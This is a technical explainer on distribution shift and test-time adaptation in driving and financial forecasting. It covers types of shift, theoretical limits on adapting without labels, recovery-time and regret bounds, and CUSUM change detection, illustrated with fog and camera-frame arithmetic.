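# Distribution shift and test-time adaptation in driving and financial forecasting: what adapting during operation can and cannot guarantee

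## What changes after deployment, and what it means to adapt

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means letting a machine-learning model change itself while it is in use. Engineers usually train a model on examples with known answers, stop training, and ship the result. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach the train-then-infer paradigm. It works as long as the inputs resemble the training examples, but in driving and financial markets they regularly stop doing so.

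A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) enters a fog bank. Its camera records 10 frames a second, so one second later the car is 25 metres into the fog and the camera has delivered ten washed-out frames. The camera and software work exactly as they did a minute ago, but the network that finds lanes and pedestrians was trained mostly on clear-weather images, and it will get no feedback on which of its last ten outputs were right.

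Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The correct answer for an input is its label. People label training data by hand, but in use labels are missing or late. Late labels are normal in finance, where a forecast of next month's return gets its label next month and a loan may take years to default. The original trained model, left unchanged, is the frozen model, and adaptation is worthwhile only if it performs better than the frozen model.

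### Kinds of shift

Training data, made up of inputs x and labels y, follow a joint distribution p(x, y). Under a shift, the data seen after deployment follow a different one. Which part of the distribution has changed matters, because a correction that works for one kind of shift can make another worse.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), stays the same. In thin fog, the standard example, contrast drops and colours fade, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". The market equivalent is a forecasting model, fitted in quiet years, that starts to receive daily price swings twice as large, while a swing of a given size still predicts what it used to. Most TTA methods address covariate shift, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). In practice, covariate shift can be hard to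 separate from other kinds of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, since a model that rates borrowers by income slowly becomes outdated. But if an income that once marked a safe borrower no longer does, p(y|x) has changed as well, and the example is at least partly another kind of shift.

Prior shift is a change in how often each class occurs, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, pedestrians go from rare to common when a car leaves the motorway for a town centre. In a recession more borrowers default, though a defaulter's application form may look the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a simple correction for when the new class frequencies are known. It multiplies the predicted probability of each class by the ratio of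 its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Without labels, the system has to estimate the new frequencies first.

Concept shift changes the relation between x and y, so the same x now calls for a different y. At roadworks in much of Europe, temporary yellow lines override the white ones, so a white line that used to bound the lane no longer does. In credit, the usual example is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general. Without labels, adapting can be impossible, because if p(x) has stayed the same, the inputs contain no trace of the change.

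*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) includes a small model that shows how adapting to the wrong kind of shift can increase error. Two equally common classes produce a single measurement, normally distributed around −2 for one class and +2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The frozen model separates them at zero and misclassifies 2.3% of cases. Suppose the average of the incoming data then rises to +1. One possible explanation is that every measurement has increased by 1, as when a sensor drifts. The frozen model's error then rises to 8.0%, and moving the threshold to the new average brings it back to 2.3%. Another is that the positive class now makes up three quarters of the cases. The frozen model's error then stays at 2.3%, and moving the threshold to the new average raises it to 11.9%, because the best threshold has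 moved slightly the other way, to −0.27. The average alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. Richer statistics can help, but not always. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift.

Real fog combines several kinds of shift. Covariate shift describes thin fog well. Fog dense enough to hide a person completely causes concept shift, because a patch of plain grey that used to mean nothing was there now means someone might be. Pedestrians and cyclists may also stay at home, which changes the class frequencies.

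Shifts also differ in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures speed by the number of samples between the old conditions and the new ones, which for a camera means the number of frames. If the edge of a fog bank is 50 metres deep, the car crosses it in 20 frames, and the shift is effectively abrupt. Dusk takes half an hour, or 18,000 frames, and is gradual. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "gradual" more narrowly, for shifts in which old and new conditions coexist for a while, like patches of fog with clear air between them, and calls a continuous change, like thickening haze, "incremental". Night and winter recur, so a system that has kept its earlier settings could restore them. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives examples of abrupt, slow and recurring shifts in fraud detection, namely a policy change that brings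 new tactics overnight, fraudsters who refine their methods over months, and a spike every Black Friday.

### Decisions that change the next input

When a car's vision system makes an error, the error can change what the car sees next, whereas a program that sorts holiday photographs can get one picture wrong without affecting the next. Suppose fog makes the lane detector place a line 20 centimetres too far to the left, and the car steers left. The next frame shows the road from an off-centre position. Careful human drivers seldom took that position, so the training data contain few such views, and another error becomes more likely.

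*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound for this effect. If a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, compared with Tε if its inputs were independent. With one error in 10,000 frames and ten seconds of driving (T = 100), the worst case is one expected mistake instead of a hundredth of one. The bound is tight because mistakes do grow this way on some problems. They grow only in proportion to T if the policy's error stays low in the situations its own actions create and a good driver could undo a mistake within a few steps. The paper's method, DAgger, works towards this by having an expert label the situations that the learner's own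 driving produces and then retraining on them.

The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this, and so can policies that commit to several actions at once. But in the fog, a car that commits to eight actions at ten a second travels 20 metres before any new frame can influence its driving.

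Those results concern policies that stay fixed. Adaptation adds a second feedback loop. The model also updates on the off-centre frames, so a mistake can change the model as well as the car's position. In trading, the system's actions often have less effect on the data it sees next, because a small order hardly moves the price. But today's trades still determine the holdings the system starts with tomorrow, and a large fund's orders do move the prices on which its model then adapts.

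Sequences also carry less information than the same number of independent samples, since ten frames of one fog bank are close to one picture repeated ten times. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a batch of B correlated samples is equivalent to about B/C independent ones, with C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ). Here ϱ ranges from 0 to just below 1 and is higher when the influence of the past fades more slowly. At ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 32 frames, collected over 3.2 seconds and 80 metres of road, is equivalent to about six independent frames. The formula comes from an upper bound on the noise, so the true loss of information may be smaller.

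A model's decisions affect its later inputs, and tests differ in whether they include this feedback. Open-loop testing runs the model on recorded data, which its decisions cannot alter. Closed-loop testing, on a track or in a simulator, lets the model's decisions change what happens next. A trading backtest is normally open-loop because the recorded prices do not respond to the model's orders. Open-loop tests are repeatable and need few resources, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery.

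Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree badly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven driving systems and compared the distance between planned and recorded paths with the score in a closed-loop simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score. With only seven systems, −0.36 is indistinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest path error but came second to last in the simulator. An open-loop score based on collisions, road departures and progress instead of this distance predicted simulator results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, one very cautious system ranked third on that score but fifth in the simulator, because the simulator penalised driving too slowly.

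### Adapting, and the alternatives to it

In Zhou and colleagues' formalization, the model at time t has parameters θₜ. The model makes predictions on a batch of unlabelled inputs, and an update rule then changes θₜ to θₜ₊₁ by reducing a proxy loss. This loss stands in for the true error and can be computed without labels, for example from the model's own uncertainty. Niu and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, in which the update may change any writable state, including stored examples or the input itself, as long as the deployed system then uses what was changed. Some methods restore the original state after every input or episode, while others carry each change forward, along with any errors it contains.

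Engineers can also prepare a car for fog by training for robustness, which means adding real or simulated fog to the training data so that the frozen model copes. They can test the finished model before anyone relies on it, but this training does little for conditions that nobody thought of. Another option is to retrain offline. The car stores data from its foggy drive, people label the frames, and a better model is ready weeks later. Niu and colleagues place this outside test-time learning, because the improvement reaches cars only through a separate pipeline. A manufacturer would then send the retrained model to the whole fleet, so one round of checks covers every car, but any fault it misses also affects them all. By contrast, TTA can leave each car with its own model that no one has tested.

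A network with memory falls between a fixed model that ignores recent history and one that updates its weights during operation. Its input includes the last few seconds of frames, so its activations change in fog while its weights stay the same. Niu and colleagues do not count this as test-time learning. The distinction matters for a safety case because the rule that turns recent history into output is fixed, and engineers can examine it in advance.

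A system can also leave the model unchanged and plan more carefully. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models on the same driving data and took strong disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. They scored each plan by the lowest rating any model gave it, then chose the plan with the highest score. When uncertainty was too great for any plan to look safe, a variant asked a human driver what to do and learned from the answer. This restores labels, but if the driver takes two seconds to respond, a car moving at 25 m/s has already travelled 50 metres.

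### Four promises

"Adaptation improves the model" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that the adapted model has a lower mean error than the frozen model over some collection of test cases. The mean can improve even when many cases get worse. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took a network that outlines the heart in MRI scans and adapted it to 230 scans from a different make of scanner. The mean Dice score, which measures overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1, rose by 0.00006, but 58.7% of the scans scored worse.

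Averages across conditions have the same weakness, and they overstate the benefit for weather such as fog. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs with artificial damage, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports gains of 26 to 28 percentage points for noise but only about 5 for weather, the group that includes simulated fog. Most of the conditions in which adaptation did worse than the frozen model were also in the weather group. The gains for weather were small partly because the frozen model was already fairly accurate there, which left less room for improvement.

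A long-run guarantee limits the error rate over a long period. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the outcome on 90% of days over ten years has met such a guarantee, even if all the misses fall in one market crash. Zhou and colleagues derive a guarantee of this type, in which the excess error may exceed a tolerance in at most a fraction ρ of time steps. At 10 frames per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames. If ρ is 1%, 360 of them may be bad, and if those come in a row, they last 36 seconds, or 900 metres at 90 km/h. Low risk for most of the time is not enough for a car, although Zhou and colleagues consider such a guarantee a good match for autonomous driving and trading because risk there must be low for the majority of the time. They also measure excess error against the best model that the proxy loss can find near the original weights, so a system could meet the guarantee and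 still do worse than the frozen model.

Correctness at each step is a much stronger guarantee. It requires the probability of an error larger than the tolerance to stay below a limit at every step, including the first frames after fog appears.

The remaining promise is that the adapted model will never do worse than the frozen one. Hardly any update can keep this promise for every input, because a rule that changes answers will eventually change a correct one. A more workable promise is that expected error will be no higher than the frozen model's in each condition the system meets. A system can keep it trivially by not adapting, an action that Jhawar and Wang call KEEP and include among the system's choices. Wang and colleagues built a rule that decides scan by scan whether to accept the adaptation, and it reverted to the frozen model's output for 130 of the 230 heart scans. The share of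 scans made worse fell from 58.7% to 20.0% on the benchmark for which they had designed the rule. Mean accuracy was the same as the frozen model's, so the benefit came from undoing harm that adaptation had caused.

Safety usually needs both of these stronger promises, as neither implies the other. If the frozen model misses 30 of 100 pedestrians in dense fog and the adapted one misses 29, the adapted model is no worse, but the car is still unsafe to drive at 25 m/s. An adapted model with a 4% error rate at each step stays within a 5% limit, but it is worse than the frozen model if that model's error rate would have been 1%. Engineers tested the frozen model, so their evidence carries over to the adapted version only if adaptation has not made it worse. The limit must hold at each step because safe driving elsewhere does not make up for a collision. In trading, a long-run promise is often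 enough because gains can offset losses, unless a single loss is large enough to close the account.

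## What can be guaranteed without labels

A guarantee about adaptation is a claim about the system's error, which the system cannot measure without labels. Any guarantee must therefore rest on an assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. Most test-time adaptation methods assume covariate shift, but that assumption by itself guarantees very little.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

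*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learner that must pick a classifier for new conditions, using labelled examples from the training conditions and unlabelled examples from the new ones. A car that adapts on the road usually has less information, because it carries the trained model but not the training data, so the limits on this learner also apply to the car.

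They examined three assumptions. The first is covariate shift. The second is that the inputs look similar before and after the change, as measured by a distance d. For any two classifiers in the family that the learner may choose from, the inputs on which they disagree may be more common in one condition than in the other. The distance d is twice the largest such difference in frequency across all pairs. The third assumption is that a single classifier in the family works well in both conditions. This is measured by λ, the smallest sum of error rates in the two conditions that any one classifier in the family can achieve.

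If the inputs before and after the shift are similar (small d) and one classifier in the family does well on both (small λ), the error of any classifier in the family changes by at most λ + d. For example, a model with 2% error in training, λ = 3% and d = 5% has at most 10% error after the shift. This guarantee already holds for the frozen model, which doesn't use the unlabelled data, so it gives no reason to adapt.

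Covariate shift plus only one of the other two assumptions is not enough to guarantee a low error rate. For any algorithm and any amount of data, some labelling of the new inputs satisfies covariate shift and that one assumption but still gives the algorithm an error rate of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

The simplest example uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training data occupy the odd positions and all have label 0, while the new data occupy the even positions and all have label 1. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both sets, so the inputs look alike. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so none has two different labels. Yet a threshold fitted to the training data is wrong almost everywhere in the new data. Camera images pose much the same problem, because a car practically never records the same image twice,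 so a rule that identical images keep their labels doesn't restrict the labels of foggy frames. Engineers who invoke covariate shift usually mean the stronger assumption that similar images have similar labels, and any guarantee then depends on how similar the images are.

Unlabelled data can also make things worse. A common way to use them is reweighting, which retrains the model with more weight on those training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The classifiers available answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top tenth. After deployment, all inputs fall between 0.9 and 1. Training examples in that range have label 1, so reweighting moves the cut-off to 1. If the new labels are also 1, the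 error falls from 100% to 0. If they are 0, the original model was right every time and reweighting takes its error from 0 to 100%. The learner receives exactly the same data in both cases. (The second case breaks covariate shift as described here, but Ben-David and colleagues restore it by interleaving old and new inputs, as in the odd and even positions.)

Unlabelled data are still useful under a strong enough assumption. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which most of the required sample can be unlabelled and the number of labels needed stays at its usual level. However, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

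### Two situations, one set of evidence

A deployed system may only have to choose between keeping the frozen model and applying one of a few updates, which takes less information than learning a whole new classifier. Jhawar and Wang ask when unlabelled evidence is enough for that choice.

The counterexample has three possible inputs, which can stand for three kinds of image patch in fog. The frozen model reports a pedestrian only for the first kind, and the adapted model only for the second. The three kinds make up 45%, 25% and 30% of all patches in each of two possible worlds, but the worlds differ in how pedestrians are distributed among the kinds.

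| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians among patches of kind 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Pedestrians among patches of kind 2 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Pedestrians among patches of kind 3 | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Error rate if the system keeps the frozen model | 0.5625 | 0.2100 |
| Error rate if it adapts | 0.2500 | 0.5275 |

A selector that receives only unlabelled patches adapts with some probability p, which is the same in both worlds because the patches have the same distribution in both. The selector is therefore right with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, it is wrong half the time, whatever rule it uses. With more than two actions to choose from, it is wrong at least half the time. Observing an hour of fog instead of a second does not improve these odds. Each wrong choice adds at least 0.3125 to the error rate, so the average avoidable error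 is at least 0.156.

Exact equality of the evidence in the two worlds is a strong condition, but the result weakens only gradually as the evidence diverges. Total variation (TV) measures how far two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The selector errs with probability at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation between the evidence in the two worlds. At TV = 0.2, the error probability is at least 40%.

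This result depends on the equal prior. If a manufacturer knows that world A accounts for nine foggy days in ten, a car that always adapts is right on nine foggy days in ten. But that knowledge must come from labels collected earlier, because the manufacturer cannot infer it from the fog alone.

If the same action is best in every situation that could have produced the evidence, the system can take it safely without knowing which situation it is in. However, it is hard to list all of these situations, and a different action may be best in one that is left out.

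That evidence often leaves out the order in which images arrive. Many TTA methods carry changes forward, so the same images in a different order can produce a different model. Jhawar and Wang presented identical sets of images both shuffled and in correlated runs. The best action changed in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs in 100 classes, and in 33 of 36 pairs on DomainNet-126, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches. On DomainNet-126, a selector whose statistics ignored order picked the best action 45.6% of the time, the same rate as always keeping the frozen model. Using eleven numbers that describe how the frozen model's outputs varied over successive windows raised this to 93.3%.

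That case was fairly easy because the frozen model was best in every correlated stream, so the selector mostly had to recognise correlation. The advantage of order-aware statistics disappeared when the researchers randomised the deployment conditions on CIFAR-100-C.

### How large a shift has to be before adapting helps

Even when the system knows what kind of shift it faces, it has to estimate the size from a limited number of inputs. Jhawar and Wang work this out exactly for the two-class model from the previous section, now with class means −μ and +μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose every measurement moves by an amount s. Keeping the frozen threshold at zero gives an error of

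½[Φ(−(μ + s)/σ) + Φ((s − μ)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This grows with the size of s. Recentring moves the threshold to the average of n new unlabelled samples. It cancels s completely, so its expected error is the same for every s, but the average of a finite sample is noisy and the threshold inherits that noise.

One curve rises from the lowest possible error and the other is flat and slightly above it, so they cross exactly once on each side of zero. Below the critical shift, keeping is better. Above it, recentring is better. For large n the critical shift is approximately

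√(μ² + σ²)/√n.

When the threshold is close to its ideal position, the extra error grows with the square of its distance from that position. Keeping the threshold leaves it at distance s, while recentring leaves it at a random distance whose mean square is (μ² + σ²)/n. The two therefore give about the same extra error on average when s² = (μ² + σ²)/n.

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

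| Samples n | Time at 10 frames a second | Distance at 25 m/s | Critical shift | Error after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 25 m | 0.71 | 5.1% |
| 25 | 2.5 s | 62.5 m | 0.45 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 10 s | 250 m | 0.22 | 2.5% |

The best achievable error is 2.3%. When the true shift is 0.3, the frozen threshold has an error of 2.8%. Recentring on 25 samples raises that error, while recentring on 100 lowers it.

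At these settings, chance differences in the class mix account for four fifths of the variance in the batch average, which is why the formula includes μ as well as σ. A batch of 25 with 15 positives and 10 negatives has an average 0.4 too high even if the individual measurements contain no noise.

The theorem gives the boundary, but the true shift is unknown during operation, so we cannot determine which side of the boundary a deployed system is on. Even with no shift, the average of a 25-sample batch is more than 0.45 from zero about a third of the time. The theorem also assumes independent samples, so the times in the table are underestimates for a camera, whose successive frames are correlated.

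Under prior shift, recentring moves the threshold the wrong way, as in the previous section's example. If positives make up a share π of the cases, the average moves to μ(2π − 1), which is above zero when positives are more common. The best threshold is

(σ²/2μ) · log((1 − π)/π),

which is below zero. At the ideal threshold, a small move to either side loses as many cases of one class as it gains of the other. When positives become more common, that balance point lies further into the negative class, because borderline cases are now more likely to be positive.

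At π = 0.9, the average is +1.6 and the best threshold is −0.55. The frozen model's error is still 2.3%, compared with 1.2% at the best threshold and 31% after full recentring. A larger batch does not help here, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise.

Neural networks can fail in a similar way. Many contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using their mean and spread. A popular form of adaptation recomputes these statistics on incoming images. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this method combined with averaging over mirrored images, using a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The combination worked well when the picture styles were mixed or arrived in blocks. When images of the same class arrived together, accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged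 model.

### How long recovery takes

The keep-or-recentre theorem covers a single update. Zhou and colleagues study how many steps a model needs to recover from a shift when it updates repeatedly.

Their central assumption connects the proxy loss ψ, which the system can compute, to the true loss ℓ, which it cannot. A gradient gives the direction in parameter space in which a loss rises fastest, and training steps go the opposite way. A step that lowers the proxy loss will lower the true loss only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Formally,

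⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ,

where α > 0 is the strength of the alignment and ζ ≥ 0 allows for some systematic disagreement. This must hold throughout a neighbourhood of the original parameters, and the model must stay inside that neighbourhood. The losses also have to be smooth and suitably curved there.

Recovery time τ is the first step after which the probability of excess error above ε stays at or below δ. This bound applies to each step separately, so δ = 1% allows either a few scattered bad frames among the next 600 or a 1% chance that all 600 are bad.

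No algorithm that learns from noisy proxy gradients can guarantee a recovery time below a constant times

C / (B · α(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²).

B is the batch size, and C is the correction for correlated samples from the previous section. With a perfectly aligned proxy (ζ = 0), this is proportional to C/(Bα²ε). A plain gradient method with a suitable step size achieves, up to a constant,

(C/(Bα²ε)) · log((Δ + ε)/ε),

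where Δ is the size of the shift. The two bounds agree apart from the logarithm. Halving the alignment quadruples the recovery time, while halving the permitted error roughly doubles it. A better algorithm cannot gain much under these assumptions, so improvement has to come from better feedback.

The upper bound assumes that ζ is at most αcεδ/2, where c describes the curvature of the loss. For ε = δ = 5%, that limit is 0.00125αc, so the proxy can be only slightly misleading. Zhou and colleagues remark that recovery is impossible for any algorithm when the condition fails, but their lower bound does not prove this, because it shrinks as ζ grows. The condition is sufficient for recovery, but it is less clear whether it is necessary.

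The simplified upper bound also omits the dependence on δ. In the full version, the bound on recovery time is proportional to 1/δ, and δ also appears inside the logarithm. Tightening δ from 5% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the bound by more than 50. For a car, this increase is the main difficulty. The lower bound hardly changes with δ, so the theory doesn't establish how much of the increase is necessary.

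In a one-parameter simulation, the measured recovery times followed the predicted pattern. With batches of 16, recovery took 322 steps at α = 0.05, 77 at 0.1 and 19 at 0.2. With α fixed at 0.2, it took 323.5 steps with single samples and 6 with batches of 64. Larger batches need fewer steps, but a camera takes longer to fill each one. Recovery took between 304 and 384 samples at every batch size, which at 10 frames a second is at least 30 seconds, or 760 metres of motorway. The simulation's constants do not come from a car, but the trade-off between batch size and waiting time applies to any sensor with a fixed frame rate.

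Correlation between frames makes the wait longer. The effective batch size is B/C, with C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ) as before. At ϱ = 0.81, C is 37, so 64 frames collected over 160 metres count as 1.7 independent ones. The formula is pessimistic because it sums the largest possible covariance between every pair of frames in the batch. If the correlation between frames fell by exactly a tenth with each frame of separation, the standard calculation would still give only about four independent frames.

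Neither paper proves that this effective number can replace n in the keep-or-recentre formula. One result bounds the noise in a gradient, and the other gives the exact error of a threshold when samples are independent. Both suggest that correlated frames make adaptation harder.

Zhou and colleagues measured whether the alignment assumption holds for Tent, a method that updates a model to make its predictions more confident. On ImageNet-C, a large set of damaged photographs, alignment was +0.171 when images arrived in random order, and accuracy rose by 14.66 points. Under the strongest temporal correlation, alignment fell to −0.028 and accuracy dropped by 12.65 points, with no improvement on any of the 15 kinds of damage. The sign of the alignment predicted well whether Tent would succeed or fail, but its size was less informative across datasets, since CIFAR-10-C had the weakest alignment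 of the three benchmarks and the largest gain.

Computing the alignment requires the gradient of the true loss, which requires labels. A car in fog has no labels, so it cannot check the assumption its recovery guarantee depends on. That assumption failed on strongly correlated input, which is what a car's camera normally produces.

### A bounded total permits a bad minute

In online learning, a model updates after each new observation, and researchers usually measure its performance by regret, which is its total loss over a run minus that of a reference model. For changing conditions, they use dynamic regret, in which the reference model may change at every step. Niu and colleagues describe a test-time adaptation method, Ada-ReAlign, with a dynamic regret bound that depends on how much the environment varies.

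Two cars each drive for an hour at 10 frames a second, or 36,000 frames. One has an excess loss of 0.01 on every frame. The other matches the reference for 59 minutes and has an excess loss of 0.6 per frame for the remaining minute. Both have a total regret of 360, so total regret does not distinguish small, steady errors from a short, severe failure. A bound that grows more slowly than the length of the run can still allow such a failure. If regret is at most the square root of the number of frames, it can reach 190 in that hour, enough for 19 seconds of complete failure at an excess loss of 1 per frame.

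If a change in conditions set off the second car's bad minute, a guaranteed recovery time of 30 seconds would make large errors unlikely in the second half of that minute. It promises nothing about the first half. Zhou and colleagues also convert recovery time into a long-run share of bad steps, which is at most

δ + (K + 1)τ/T

for K changes in a run of T steps. With one update per frame, δ = 1%, a recovery time of 300 frames and nine changes in the hour, the share is at most 9.3%. If conditions change every 30 seconds, as they might in patchy fog, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

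We can derive a bound on regret from the share of bad steps, but regret alone does not show when the errors happened. Total regret may be the right measure for a trading system that can absorb a temporary loss. For a car, we need to know how long a bad period can last and what happens during it.

### What a few labels change

Even a few labels can help, since missing labels cause most of these difficulties. Gui, Li and Ji (2024) prove in *Active Test-Time Adaptation* that adding any share of labelled examples from the new conditions to the training data can tighten the upper bound on error in those conditions. The improvement may be modest. The bound has one term for the shift and another for the limited sample size. If 5% of the training examples come from the new conditions and all examples are weighted equally, the shift term shrinks by 5% and the sample-size term stays the same. A tighter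 bound also does not guarantee that the actual error falls.

Labels can do more when the system uses them to choose between models. Zhang and colleagues built PORTAL, a controller that compares the predictions of several candidate models, including the unchanged one, and requests labels only while they could still change the choice. Each label scores every candidate at once, but it helps distinguish them only if they disagree on that input. In the test where images of the same class arrived together, PORTAL reached 51.28% accuracy, slightly above the unchanged model and far above the 22.58% reached by adapting constantly.

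Where adaptation already works, selection uses labels and can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, always adapting reached 79.65% accuracy without labels, while PORTAL reached 79.26% with about 612 labels. On ImageNet-C, selection kept 73% of the gain from always adapting, using three labels per batch to select and three more to train.

The labels must also be representative. If the adapted model is 5 percentage points better overall but looks 5 points worse on a biased sample of labelled cases, more labels from that sample make the wrong choice more likely. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per comparison, the probability of choosing the wrong model under Zhang and colleagues' formula rises from 69% after 25 labels to 98% after 400. Lending could easily produce this kind of bias, because a borrower who defaults early supplies a label long before one who repays in full.

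### Which assumptions buy which promise

Another usable assumption is that conditions change gradually. Niu and colleagues report an error bound for models that retrain on their own predictions while conditions change in small, ordered steps. Dusk might satisfy this assumption, but the edge of a fog bank that the car crosses in two seconds probably would not.

| Assumption | What it buys | Can the system check it without labels? |
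|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs, and one classifier that suits both conditions | The frozen model's error rises by at most λ + d | It can estimate d but not λ |
| A pure translation with balanced classes, larger than the critical shift | Lower expected error than the frozen model | Only partly; the average cannot rule out prior shift, though richer statistics may |
| The same best action in every situation that fits the evidence | The best expected error on the menu, so no worse than the frozen model if keeping it is an option | Only against a list of situations that engineers drew up beforehand |
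| An aligned proxy loss and infrequent changes | A limited recovery time and a limited share of bad steps, relative to the best model the proxy can find | No, because alignment depends on the true loss |
| Small, ordered changes, with further regularity conditions | A bound on error after gradual self-training | It can track changes in the inputs but not in their labels |
| Limited total variation in the environment, for suitable methods | A bound on total excess loss | Not fully, because labels may change while inputs look the same |
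| Some representative labels | A more reliable choice between keeping and adapting | It needs labels, and evidence that they are representative |

None of these assumptions makes adaptation correct at every step. The gradient method that Zhou and colleagues analyse predicts on each batch before updating on it, so it processes the first foggy frames with a model that has not yet adapted to fog. The car travels 2.5 metres per frame. A safety guarantee for those frames has to come from tests of the frozen model in fog, or from limits on what the car does while its perception is unreliable.

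## Detecting a change and monitoring the adapted model

A car's software must detect fog before it can respond to it. The detection delay is the time between a change in conditions and the alarm. The software can look for a change in the inputs, which it can measure directly, or for a rise in the model's error, which it has to infer without labels. Either alarm can go off without the other, because inputs can change without increasing the model's error, and the model can fail on inputs that look ordinary.

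### The cumulative-sum test

Suppose the software gives each frame a haze score. In clear weather the scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In fog they average 1, with the same spread. One score of 1.5 is weak evidence of fog, because about one clear frame in fifteen scores at least that high, but ten such scores in a row would be convincing. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up this evidence frame by frame.

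The evidence from a frame is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable its score is in fog, divided by how probable it is in clear weather. For these two bell curves, a score x gives evidence x − 0.5. The test keeps a running total W and sets it back to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + xₙ − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. Six frames might look like this:

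| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze score | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Evidence | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Running total W | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

In clear weather the evidence averages −0.5 per frame, so the total stays near zero. In fog it averages +0.5 and the total climbs. The reset prevents an hour of clear driving from building up a negative total that foggy frames would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

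### The shortest possible delay

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on this trade-off, which *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes along with later refinements. Lorden measured false alarms by γ, the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed. He measured delay by its average in the worst case, over both the time of the change and the data before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when W is zero.

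For large γ, no test can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

log γ / I,

where I is the average evidence per frame after the change, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). CUSUM with a threshold of log γ achieves this. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, provided that the threshold gives exactly that false-alarm rate.

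If the manufacturer accepts one false alarm per 100 hours, γ is 3.6 million frames, and its natural logarithm is 15.1. A shift of one standard deviation provides 0.5 nats of evidence per frame. Dividing 15.1 by 0.5 gives a detection delay of about 30 frames, or 3 seconds, during which the car travels 75 metres.

The formula is approximate. A more precise calculation gives a best threshold of 13.2 and a delay of 27 frames. Individual delays also vary around the average. With a threshold of 15.1, about one alarm in twenty comes more than 50 frames, or 125 metres, after the change.

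If the fog shifts the score by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, so the delay depends heavily on the size of that shift.

| Shift in standard deviations | Nats per frame | Frames | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 121 | 302 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 75 m |
| 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 19 m |

Reducing false alarms from one per 100 hours to one per 10,000 hours adds comparatively little delay, about 9 frames for a shift of one standard deviation. An engineer who wants faster alarms should therefore look for a better signal before accepting more false alarms.

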